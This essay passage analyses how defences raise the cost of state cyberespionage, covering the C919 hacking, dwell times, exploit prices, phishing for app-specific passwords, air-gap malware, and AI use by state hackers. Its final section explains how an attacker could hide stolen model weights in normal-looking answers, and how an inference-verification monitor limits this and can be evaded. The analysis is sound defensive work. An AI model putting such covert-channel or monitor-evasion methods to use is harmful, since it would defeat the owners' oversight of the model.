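China's state-owned aircraft maker, COMAC, chose an engine for its C919 airliner from CFM International, a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* (Paganini, 2019) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike found that hackers it called Turbine Panda began breaking into foreign aviation companies in January 2010, after COMAC had chosen the engine. The targeted companies made parts and technology that China would need to build such an engine itself.

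The hackers usually broke in over the network with a program called Sakula. In the rare cases when this failed, an intelligence officer recruited a Chinese employee of the target company to install Sakula from inside, usually with a USB drive, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) describes a 2013 case in which an employee at Safran's site in Suzhou, China, put the malware on the company's network, giving the ministry's hackers access to its data.

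In the attacker's choice model, agents and hacking are alternatives, but at Safran an agent made the hacking possible. The Suzhou employee did not need to understand engines or spend years carrying documents out. Once he plugged in a USB drive, the hackers could copy far more than he could have carried. Better network security had forced the ministry to take an extra step, but it did not necessarily reduce the amount stolen.

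The extra step exposed the ministry to more risk. A hacker who stays in China is almost impossible to arrest, but an officer who recruits employees of foreign companies must meet people and may have to travel. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu branch, in April 2018 after he came to meet an engineer from GE's aviation business who was cooperating with the FBI. Belgium extradited Xu to the United States, where a jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2021 and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

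Xu had been trying to get information about GE's engine technology from the engineer himself, including a list of the files on his work laptop. In that operation, an agent could have replaced an intrusion. The same ministry used people differently in the two operations, and neither is evidence that it recruited them because hacking in general had become harder.

The arrest also came too late to protect much of what the hackers wanted. In 2016, after nearly six years of intrusions, China's state engine company unveiled the CJ-1000AX, an engine intended for the C919. Nobody has published an estimate of how much longer the engine would have taken without theft, and a company can announce an engine long before airlines can use it. Still, Xu's capture may have done more to protect GE's later work than to protect the designs the hackers had already collected.

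CrowdStrike did not expect the arrests of Xu and another suspect, Ji Chaoqun, to deter China from major new campaigns, because many of the other hackers involved would probably never go to prison. But it found that the ministry had warned Chinese security researchers and hackers not to attend conferences or hacking contests abroad, in case they were arrested. As a result, the researchers lost prizes and professional contacts.

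The Chinese state may even have benefited from keeping Chinese researchers away from foreign contests, where they had revealed flaws in widely used products and given manufacturers a chance to fix them. Computerworld's *China supported C919 airliner development through cyberespionage* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the researchers' employers instead had to report flaws to a Chinese centre affiliated with the ministry. If the ministry could use those flaws before the manufacturers could fix them, it gained new tools for future intrusions.

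### How long intruders stay unseen

Since 2011, Mandiant, now part of Google, has published the median time intruders spend in a network before someone detects them. The figure fell from 416 days in 2011 to 78 in 2018 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Organizations have also become much better at finding intruders themselves. In 2011, 94 percent of Mandiant's clients learned of intrusions from outsiders, but in 2025 clients discovered 52 percent of intrusions on their own.

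Most of these investigations do not involve state spies. Criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, so more ransom cases lower the median even if detection of spies does not improve. In 2025, victims who learned of an intrusion from their attackers did so after a median of seven days. Espionage intrusions lasted a median of 122 days, almost nine times the overall median of 14 days. Mandiant does not give comparable espionage medians for earlier years, so the fall in the overall median from 416 to 14 days does not show how much harder spying has become.

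The recent rise is equally hard to interpret. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes it to more sophisticated attackers who are better at evading defences. But espionage groups also made up 16 percent of the groups that Mandiant saw in 2025, up from 8 percent the year before, according to the edition for executives, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). A larger share of espionage groups would raise the overall median even if every type of attacker remained in place for as long as before. The apparent increase in the median for intrusions reported by outsiders may also be a mistake. The 2026 edition gives 11 days for 2024 and 25 for 2025, but Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, had given 26 days for 2024.

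At the other extreme, intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives Chinese espionage groups hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the median of 122 days, because a few very long intrusions affect an average more than a median. All these figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a year-long intrusion, they may have no record of how it began or what the intruder took.

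If a spy steals at a constant rate, catching them after 122 days instead of 393 would prevent about 69 percent of the loss. As with the atomic bomb design, earlier detection would not protect a file copied in the first week.

### The move to network equipment

Many organizations run endpoint detection and response software on their office computers and servers. It records what programs do and warns security staff when something looks suspicious. Most routers, firewalls and gateways for remote workers cannot run this software. A common explanation for recent Chinese spying through this equipment is that better monitoring of office computers pushed state groups towards it.

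Individual cases support part of that explanation. Mandiant reports that UNC5807, a Chinese espionage group whose activity resembles that of Salt Typhoon, breaks into telecommunications companies' network equipment and copies the traffic passing through it. The group moves stolen data to equipment at the edge of the network, where monitoring is weaker, before sending it out. Another Chinese group, UNC5221, installs its programs on systems that cannot run the monitoring software. It used two previously unknown flaws in the same remote-access product within three months, despite the manufacturer's efforts to keep it out.

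These groups clearly know where monitoring is weak, but to show that monitoring moved them there, we would need to know where they worked before it improved. Google's figures on zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers use before the manufacturer has released a fix, give a rough idea of how attackers' targets have changed. The table combines the latest counts from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) with some earlier figures reported in Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*.

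| Zero-days that Google tracked | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Business products | about 36 (37% of 98 in the original count) | 36 | 43 |
| Security and networking products | no figure | 20 (original count) | 21 |
| Used by Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |

The share of zero-days in business products rose from 37 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose because attackers used fewer zero-days against phones, browsers and personal computers, while the number in business products hardly changed. If attackers had simply switched to business products, that number should have risen as the other fell. The number in business products did rise in 2025, but zero-days in security and networking products increased by only one.

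The number of zero-days used by Chinese groups went from 12 to 5 and back to at least 10, so it does not show a trend either. The groups' targets are more informative. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in network-edge and security equipment. Charrier and colleagues caution that the 14 edge-device zero-days they found that year are probably an undercount, because activity on such devices is so hard to see.

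Zero-day counts can also mislead because better defences can raise them. Some attacks on phones now require three or more flaws used in sequence, where fewer would once have been enough. An attacker who needs three flaws instead of one has to spend more but is counted as three times as active.

Browsers provide better evidence that hardening reduces attacks. They accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days in 2025, much less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browser makers have improved their security, but attackers may also have become better at hiding. Some attackers certainly looked for a way around the improved security. Every method researchers analyzed for escaping the browser's protective "sandbox" in 2025 exploited the operating system or hardware underneath instead of the sandbox itself.

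### Rerouting or opportunity

Attackers might have turned to network equipment even if nobody had monitored office computers. Many of its flaws are basic programming mistakes, and owners often install fixes late and leave the devices running for long periods without a restart. A router also gives an intruder access to other people's communications, which may be what a spy wants from a telephone company. Criminals attack this equipment too, although a criminal about to send a ransom note has less reason to fear discovery than a spy who hopes to stay for a year.

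The flaws exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in internet-accessible business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, not in routers or firewalls. Several of the groups exploiting them were criminals, and others were suspected Chinese spies. This looks more like opportunism than a move away from monitored computers.

The two explanations make different predictions. If monitoring causes rerouting, a group should move to network equipment soon after a victim starts monitoring its office computers, and keep using office computers at similar organizations that don't monitor theirs. It should also accept some disadvantage, such as working more slowly or using a valuable zero-day, to avoid being seen. If the equipment is simply a good opportunity, the group should attack it at both kinds of organization, and its activity should rise when someone discovers a new flaw, whether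 or not the victims have changed their monitoring. Spies and criminals should also behave more alike in this case.

Mandiant's published figures do not divide victims in this way, and its investigators see only intrusions that somebody has discovered. A company with good monitoring is more likely to notice an intruder on its office computers and remove him quickly, but an intruder on its routers may stay for a year. A count of ongoing intrusions would then show more on routers, even if no group had changed its methods. A fair comparison would need the date and place of each first break-in, which investigators often cannot establish because logs are kept only briefly.

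Monitoring and opportunity probably both contributed to the present pattern. State groups had attacked network equipment for years to get into organizations, but according to Mandiant they now carry out more of the operation from that equipment, including collecting the data. Monitoring gives them an obvious reason to stay on the equipment once they are in, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they chose to enter through it.

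If monitoring did cause the move, it also raised the attackers' costs somewhat. UNC5221 has to write separate programs for each type of device and risks losing a zero-day whenever somebody investigates. But it replaced one zero-day with another within three months, and Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese groups increasingly share such tools, which spreads the cost of developing them. In some BRICKSTORM intrusions, the spies went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and development documents. If they can use these to find new flaws in the companies' products, each successful theft will make later ones easier.

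## Prices and measurements from hardened systems

A count of intrusions doesn't measure what each one cost the intruder. A few defences have more direct evidence. Brokers publish what they will pay for a way into a phone, and Google has measured how often its sign-in checks stopped attackers targeting a particular person. Security companies have also analysed the tools that spies built to reach isolated networks.

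### What brokers offer for phone exploits

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a device. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from the researchers who develop them, then resell them, often to governments. If phones have become harder to break into, brokers should have to offer more for these exploits.

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price list. Fortune (2015) covered its opening offer, a $1 million prize for an attack on iOS 9, the iPhone's operating system at the time. The table combines later offers reported in SecurityWeek, Paganini's *Zero day broker firm Zerodium has tripled iOS exploit bounty to $1.5M* (2016) and TrendAI's analysis *Edge Under Siege*. TrendAI is a security company that buys flaws itself so that manufacturers can fix them.

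| Date | Broker | Top offer, iPhone | Top offer, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | no figure |
| Last public list | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

Excluding the Russian broker Operation Zero, the top offer for an iPhone attack rose fourteenfold in about ten years, and the top Android offer rose fiftyfold. But the latest top offers are for "zero-click" attacks, which need no action from the phone's owner, while Zerodium's 2015 prize was open to attacks that began when the owner opened a web page. Crowdfense offers $2.5 million to $3.5 million for an attack through the iPhone's browser that does need a click, five to seven times what Zerodium offered in November 2015.

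Brokers' price lists also show offers rather than completed sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks evidence about prices by reliability and puts these lists well below leaked invoices, official disclosures and well-sourced journalism. A broker may never buy anything at its advertised price, or it may pay more. Operation Zero's chief executive said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more than their public lists, which they had not updated, according to SecurityWeek. Large offers also bring publicity, and Tom's Hardware's *Zerodium To Pay $1 Million For Exploit That Breaks iOS 9's Enhanced* suggests that Zerodium chose $1 million partly to get researchers' attention. Crowdfense's total budget in 2024 was $30 million, enough for four iPhone exploits at its top price.

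Few actual sales are publicly known. Zerodium said that one team won its 2015 prize. Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI had paid $1 million for a way into the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives $900,000 for the same sale, citing a 2021 Washington Post article. Both sales were close to the offers of the time. But the evidence for the first is Zerodium's own statement, and in the second the FBI already had the phone, which foreign spies seldom do.

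Prices can also rise because buyers want exploits more. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth whatever the buyer expects to gain by using it. SecurityWeek attributes the high offers to better phone defences. The news site ForkLog points to faster updates from Apple and Google, but also to new brokers with much more money. Operation Zero's clients include Russian government agencies, according to Security Affairs, and its $20 million offer may partly reflect how few foreign researchers will sell to Russia during the war in Ukraine.

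Hacking contests offer a rough way to separate effort from demand. At contests run by TrendAI, researchers win prizes for breaking into fully updated products, and the manufacturers then learn about the flaws. The top prize for a phone in 2023 was $250,000, ten times the top prize for a home router in 2024. The broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a phone and $50,000 for a home router, a ratio of 140. If contest prizes roughly follow effort, most of the difference in Crowdfense's prices comes from demand for secret access to phones. However, the organizers choose the prizes, so they are only a loose guide to effort. TrendAI instead concludes from the same figures that flaws in network equipment are underpriced, which would help explain why state groups have moved towards such equipment.

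RAND's warning about reusable flaws also applies to actual sale prices, since a $100,000 firewall exploit used against 200 organizations costs only $500 per organization. Some attackers pay nothing for tools that took years of skilled work, funded by someone else. A reader's comment under Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) quotes press reports about Coruna, a toolkit for hacking iPhones. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, reportedly developed parts of it before the tools somehow got out.

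### How far sign-in checks stop a targeted attacker

When someone signs in to a Google account from an unfamiliar place, Google may ask for more proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often these challenges stopped real attackers. They searched the sign-in records of 214 accounts that Google had already identified as victims of targeted attacks in the spring of 2018, and found 453 challenges that Google had put to the attackers. They counted a challenge as successful if the attacker failed it, skipped it or gave up.

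| Challenge | Automated attacks stopped | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the account's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% (± 20) |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (± 6) |
| Approve a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (± 9) |

Text-message codes stopped every automated attack but only about three in four targeted ones. The researchers attribute this to attackers who choose specific targets having better tools and more time to spend on each victim.

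These percentages describe single challenges, but determined attackers try again. The successful attackers in the study faced between one and nine challenges. If each text-message challenge had an independent 76 percent chance of stopping them, three in a row would all stop them only 44 percent of the time. Repeated attempts are not independent, since someone who cannot get the code today may have the same trouble tomorrow, but the protection over a whole campaign is probably weaker than the table suggests. Google claims in *New research* (2019), a summary for the public, that its automatic protections can "help delay, and even prevent" as many as 66 percent of the targeted attacks it studied.

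A security key is a small device that checks which website sent a request before responding, so a fake sign-in page receives nothing it can relay to the real site. The sample included only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, and the keys stopped both. That is very little evidence, because a defence that failed half the time would still stop both attacks in a quarter of such samples. The keys' design is a better reason to trust them, because it defeats this kind of deception however patient the attacker is, and so comes close to preventing theft by this route.

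The study does not separate state spies from other targeted attackers, and Google's summary focuses on criminals who will break into an account for about $750. In another study, researchers hired such criminals to attack accounts they had set up themselves. Sellers often doubled their price when they found that an account had two-step sign-in, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The price of breaking into a Gmail account rose from $125 in 2017 to around $400 in 2019, which the researchers attributed to Google's security improvements. These prices are about as direct as measurements of attacker cost get, but they can mean little, since $400 may deter a jealous spouse but not an intelligence service.

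Opportunists give up much more easily. In *Sweeter than honey* (2024), researchers posted the login details of 176 decoy Gmail accounts online. Thieves got fully into only 12 (7 percent), mainly because most did not complete the second sign-in step. Even these thieves responded to an account's value. They were more likely to try an account, and tried sooner, when the post also promised access to other platforms.

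### A slower way round the checks

On 22 May 2025, Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, received an email inviting him to a consultation from a "Claudie S. Weber" at the US State Department. No such official appears to exist. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) describes how Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated the attack after Giles asked for help. *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) gives the account of Google, which thought the sender was working for the Russian state.

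The correspondence ran to more than ten exchanges over several weeks. The sender copied in invented State Department colleagues, sent an official-looking document, didn't press Giles when a date was inconvenient, and helped him solve technical problems. The sender wanted him to create and hand over app-specific passwords, which Google provides for older mail programs that cannot handle a second sign-in step. Giles believed he was registering for a government system, but each password gave the attackers lasting access to one of his accounts.

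A thief needs an app-specific password only if two-step sign-in blocks him. The attackers' pursuit of these passwords is therefore good evidence that two-step sign-in changed what they did. Nobody could establish a similar effect for the bugged typewriters in Moscow. Scott-Railton told CyberScoop that the more sophisticated groups were looking for new tricks because companies had become better at detecting hacking and users had become warier.

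The slower route worked, and Giles handed over several passwords for more than one account. His records include a suspicious sign-in on 4 June, 13 days after the first email. Google later noticed the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the sender's address. Nobody has published how much the attackers copied, but Giles expects them to release some of it mixed with forgeries. A two-week delay is worth almost nothing to the owner of a mailbox that may hold years of correspondence.

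The labour probably protected other people more than it protected Giles. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found the group typically approaches fewer than five targets at a time. A group that works on so few people at once has to leave thousands of other researchers and officials alone.

Exposure did not stop the group for long either. Google and Citizen Lab published their accounts on 18 June 2025. In late June, Google saw the group return with new email accounts and try to contact people who had answered the first time again. The group also began targeting Microsoft accounts with a different trick. By August 2026, it was still active, and Google had become more confident that it belonged to the hackers Google links to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

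Giles could have closed this route completely by enrolling in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people at high risk and does not allow app-specific passwords. The attackers spent weeks exploiting an exception that Google had kept for old software, and removing that exception would have achieved more than making it harder to exploit.

### What crosses an air gap

An air gap is a much more drastic measure than a sign-in check. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware built to cross one. It found 17 toolkits from about fifteen years, all of them for espionage and all using USB drives to carry data. Academic researchers have demonstrated many other, more exotic ways to get data out of an isolated computer, but ESET knew of no confirmed case of spies using one.

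In most of these operations, the spies infected an ordinary internet-connected computer and waited for someone to plug in a drive that would later go to the isolated network. In rarer cases, the toolkit seems to have relied on a person on site to carry the drive, so the air gap had forced the spies to recruit an agent or send someone in.

The air gap did prevent some kinds of spying. About half of the toolkits could only send data out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to take. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. If staff carry a drive across once a week, a spy who sees an interesting file name has to wait at least another week for the file, whereas on an open network he could have it in minutes. He can still steal documents, but he can hardly explore a network or follow events as they happen.

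The air gap also kept out less capable attackers. An ESET researcher quoted in TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough* said that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources, and that only advanced espionage groups had built tools for it. The gap only delayed theft by those groups. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that one of them, GoldenJackal, stole data from isolated European government systems at least three times. How long the gap delayed them is unknown, because nobody has compared similar networks with and without one.

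ESET's count is a minimum. Its products report suspicious software over the internet, so they cannot report from an isolated computer, and several toolkits were active for years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* records that ESET could not work out how the spies using Ramsay, another of the toolkits, retrieved what they had collected. The reliance on USB drives may also partly reflect what investigators can find. A program that spreads by USB drive can leave copies on every computer it passes through. The Soviet typewriter bugs sent their data out by radio, and no antivirus program would have noticed them.

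Defenders can still use this pattern. An organization that banned removable drives, or sent every file through one guarded transfer point, would have obstructed all 17 toolkits. Like the Soviet rule about manual typewriters, this would be inconvenient, and determined spies would look for another way across, but they would have to do so without the one method known to have worked repeatedly.

### Memory protection in the iPhone

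Many phone exploits depend on tricking a program into reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch. In September 2025, Apple introduced a defence against this, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17. The phone's chip gives each block of memory a tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block.

There are 16 possible tags, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. An attack that needs two independent guesses would succeed about once in 256 attempts. Crashes leave records that an investigator can study, so guessing risks exposing the attacker as well as adding work. But a clever attacker tries to avoid guessing, either by learning the tag through another flaw or by using an error that stays within a single block.

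Apple claimed that the protection would make spyware much more expensive to develop and maintain, but did not claim that it made such attacks impossible. It also said that its own specialists had failed to rebuild recent real attacks to work against the protection. Apple has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the phones, and its specialists could only try attacks they knew about or could invent.

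Brokers' offers show no clear effect so far. Crowdfense's programme dates from 2024, and its top iPhone offer was still $7 million in early 2026, several months after the new phones went on sale. This may only mean that brokers seldom update their lists. Older iPhones also lack the new chip, so a buyer whose target has an old phone has no reason to pay more.

The main advantage of memory protection over an ordinary software update is that it makes a whole family of flaws harder to exploit, including those that nobody has found yet. An update that removes one flaw stops one exploit, and the attacker can replace it with another of the same type.

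### How long a cost barrier lasts

For an intelligence service that wants continuous access to a target, the cost per year is more informative than the price of an exploit. If an exploit costs $5 million and works for two years before the manufacturer fixes the flaw, access costs $2.5 million a year. If the manufacturer starts fixing such flaws in six months, the cost rises to $10 million a year, even though the exploit's price hasn't changed. The cost stays the same for a thief who needs access only once. ForkLog reports that faster updates have shortened the lives of exploits, so the cost of watching a phone may have risen by more than the published offers have.

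Much of the price of an exploit, and much of the cost of a campaign like the one against Giles, pays for the time of scarce experts. If AI can do their work, attacks will cost less even when the defence has not changed.

State hackers are using AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. TrendAI examined files, leaked in 2025, from the computer of a hacker who probably worked for Chinese interests. He had used AI services to translate programs between programming languages, review code and do research. Translating code with AI would save a lot of time for an attacker who has to write separate tools for every make of device. Paganini reports that Google also found signs of AI-written code in a data-stealing program used by a second Russian group. A language model may also have written the first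 email to Giles, since Scott-Railton and colleagues found it fluent but rather generic.

None of this measures how much cheaper an intrusion has become. If labour had been the only limit on the group that deceived Giles, cheap AI-written emails should have let it approach far more people, yet more than a year later it was still typically approaching fewer than five at a time. The group may not have automated its work, or it may keep its campaigns small to avoid attention. Suppose each person it approaches has a 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious and telling Google. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10 percent with five targets and 64 percent with 50, and one report may be enough to expose the whole campaign. AI makes the extra 45 conversations cheaper but does not reduce that risk unless it also makes them more convincing.

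Barriers that depend on the labour an attack requires are therefore the most likely to weaken. A language model can keep working on a target for weeks at almost no cost, but it cannot make a security key authenticate to the wrong website or create an app-specific password on an account that does not allow them. It also cannot carry a USB drive into a building, although it could help write the program on the drive.

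People usually reply that defenders have the same tools, and Ellis argues that AI changes the timing for both sides. A manufacturer can use AI to search its own code for flaws before it sells a product, and to write fixes faster afterwards. In the example above, AI might cut the cost of developing the $5 million exploit to a tenth, while defenders using AI halve its working life. A year of access would then still cost the attacker only a fifth as much as before. To keep that yearly cost unchanged, the defenders would have to shorten the exploit's life to a tenth, from two years to about ten weeks.

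Whether they can do so depends less on how fast a manufacturer writes a fix than on how fast customers install it. Apple can send an update to most of its phones within weeks. A firewall's owner may leave it without the fix for a year, and during that time the manufacturer's use of AI does nothing to raise the attacker's cost. It may even lower that cost, because an attacker can compare the updated software with the old version, find the flaw the manufacturer fixed, and use it against everyone who hasn't installed the update.

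## AI model weights: slower theft and other ways to copy a model

AI may speed up an attacker's programming, but it cannot make a network connection carry more data than the owner allows. That limit matters because the weights of a large AI model can take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), which a thief still has to transfer out after breaking into the right computer. By contrast, John Walker's key lists fitted on sheets of paper, and Klaus Fuchs could hand over a bomb design in one written description.

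Few people need their own copy of the weights, because customers want the model's answers and most of the owner's staff can do their jobs without downloading the file. The owner can therefore keep the weights on a limited number of guarded machines. This disrupts work less than strict compartmentation would have at Los Alamos, where the scientists needed to discuss the whole design.

The servers that handle customer requests are the hardest to close off because they must hold the weights and constantly send data out. But the owner knows roughly how much data customers request and can cap outgoing traffic slightly above that amount. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already limits outgoing traffic.

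### File size divided by daily traffic

A cap on traffic sets a minimum time for the theft:

days needed = file size ÷ (permitted daily traffic × share of it that carries stolen data)

The table applies this to a model of one terabyte.

| Permitted traffic per day | Thief uses all of it | Thief can use 0.5 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GB | 2.4 hours | 20 days |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 200 days |
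| 100 GB | 10 days | about 5.5 years |

A thief who uses all the traffic replaces every customer's answer with pieces of the weights, so complaints would start almost at once. If the owner's staff then take an hour to shut the machines down, the thief gets about 4 percent of the file under a cap of 1,000 gigabytes a day, and 42 percent under a cap of 10,000 gigabytes a day.

Attackers can also compress the weights before copying them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that this could shorten such thefts from months to days. They favour forensic watermarks, hidden marks that help trace a stolen copy to its owner, as a cheap and effective response. A watermark does not slow the theft, but it adds to the thief's risk if he sells the model or passes it on. It adds much less risk for an intelligence service that runs the model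 on its own computers, where nobody else can examine it.

Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. If they are right, weights differ from most of the secrets in the Cold War cases. The Berlin tunnel would have been valuable even if the Soviets had closed it after a month, but a thief stopped on day 199 of a 200-day transfer may have almost nothing he can use. Slowing the theft enough to catch the thief before the transfer finishes would therefore amount to preventing it.

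The cap gives less protection as the owner's sales grow. If customers ask for ten times as much text, the owner has to permit ten times as much traffic, and the minimum time for a theft falls to a tenth. Images, speech and video take up far more data than text, so an owner that starts selling them has to raise the cap further.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A patient thief can still steal a lot under a cap by hiding data in answers that read normally. Simple filters, which look for strange text, can miss these answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a stricter check, which relies on a language model's answers being largely reproducible.

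A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who runs the same model on the same question with the same seed should get the same answer.

In the proposed scheme, one server logs every question, answer and seed. A second, isolated server reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of the model. If a thief has changed some of the words to carry hidden data, the rerun will not match. Checking an answer takes much less compute than generating it, because the model can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of token by token. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

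Rerunning a model on the same input does not always produce the same tokens, even when no one has tampered with it. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add numbers, which varies with how busy they are. Occasionally, a tiny rounding difference changes which token the model picks. In the researchers' experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could change in this way. The checking server has to accept more than one token at those points, so a thief can encode information in which one he sends.

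If the server would accept n different tokens at some position, a thief can hide at most log₂(n) bits in the choice among them. That is zero bits if only one token is acceptable, one bit if two are, and about 16 bits if any token in the vocabulary is. This limit depends only on what the server accepts, so it applies to every method of hiding data in the text, including methods not yet invented.

### The measured slowdown

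Tests of the scheme used two Llama and two Qwen models, all publicly available, with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. The models answered 500 prompts from real conversations in up to 500 tokens each. On the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry stolen data. At 16 bits per token, that is at most 0.08 bits per token, so a 500-token answer could carry at most 40 bits, or about five letters.

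This slows the theft by a factor of at least 200. A thief who could have sent out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. The researchers give the daily traffic in this example as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but they must mean gigabytes. In gigabits, the theft would take eight days at full speed and more than four years under the scheme.

The factor of 200 compares the scheme with having no checks, which would let the thief fill every answer with stolen data. If he already had to keep the answers readable to avoid attention, he was already slower, and the scheme slows him by a factor of less than 200. But the figure of 200 days is conservative, because it assumes that the thief receives every answer the company sends. If his accounts receive only 1 percent of the traffic, and he cannot intercept other customers' answers, he needs a hundred times as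 long.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to a large commercial service. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points where they could have. For a small Llama model on the researchers' own machines, the rate was 0.2 percent. With more branching, the server must accept more tokens, which gives the thief more to choose from. The main experiments also did not cover a technique that many companies use to speed up their models.

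The researchers give the false alarm rate both as 0.01 and as 0.01 percent. At the first rate, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five false alarms on average. At the second, only one such answer in 20 would set off any. Either way, one alarm proves little, so the owner has to look for patterns across many answers.

### What the scheme takes for granted

The scheme assumes that the thief controls the machines that answer questions but not the server that checks the answers. That server must run its code correctly and must not leak the weights. The logs must be complete, and the thief must be unable to alter them or predict which answers the server will check. He must also be unable to influence the seeds, because otherwise he could encode information in the choice of seed and every answer would still pass the check. Finally, he must have no other way to get the weights out, such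 as stealing a disk or signalling through the timing of the answers.

These conditions are hard to meet against RAND's strongest class of attacker, which would probably attack the checking server too. The researchers suggest that a separate team could build and run that server on isolated hardware, so that a thief has to break into two systems. They hope to help owners move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay the groundwork for SL5.

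They also state that the scheme detects hidden messages but does not by itself prevent exfiltration. Whether the data gets out depends on how the owner responds to an alarm. He can investigate later or restrict the account that received the suspicious answers. He can also hold each answer until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails, which stops the hidden data from leaving but makes customers wait longer.

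The researchers divide thefts by speed. A fast theft, perhaps from many machines at once, finishes before anyone can respond. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives security staff time to notice and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. The check pushes a thief who wants to stay hidden to steal slowly. Only the cap and a quick response help against a thief who does not mind being discovered.

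### What 200 days is worth

A longer theft gives the owner more chances to discover it. Brown and colleagues assume that the owner has a fixed chance, p, of catching the thief each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a T-day theft is (1 − p)^T. Mandiant's median of 122 days to detect an espionage intrusion corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.57 percent. At that rate, a thief who needs one day succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, while one who needs 200 days succeeds about 32 percent of the time.

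That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Mandiant's median leaves out undiscovered intrusions, so the thief's chances may be better. An AI company that watches a few machines closely may catch him sooner than Mandiant's average client would. Other monitoring has to detect him, since a thief who stays within the 0.5 percent does not set off the check on the answers.

The delay also makes the theft less valuable if the model goes out of date in the meantime. The models that other companies choose to imitate give a rough idea of how fast this happens. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Alibaba's targets in late 2025 included GPT-5, while Z.AI's targets by mid-2026 included GPT-5.5. A thief who began a 200-day theft of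 GPT-5's weights in late 2025 would have finished around the time competitors were already copying GPT-5.5.

Free alternatives matter even more than successors. Suppose developers who publish their weights catch up with the best closed models after four months. A thief who took 200 days to steal a closed model's weights would then get them about two and a half months after he could have downloaded a similar model for free. If the gap were a year, he would still get them more than five months before a similar model was free to download.

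In the attacker's formula, weights whose value halves every four months would keep about 32 percent of it after 200 days. Because the thief also has only a 32 percent chance of finishing, the expected value of the theft would be about a tenth of what the weights were worth at the start. If their value halved every two years, the weights would keep 83 percent of it after 200 days, and most of the benefit of the delay would come from the chance to catch the thief.

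However, the gap between a stolen model and newer ones is only a rough guide to how much value the stolen weights have lost. Two models with the same average test score can differ greatly at the task the thief cares about, such as finding software flaws. A model that can help someone make a weapon also remains dangerous after a better one appears, especially if a thief has removed its safeguards. And while the owner's customers still rely on the old model, the thief can study it in private for weaknesses to use against them.

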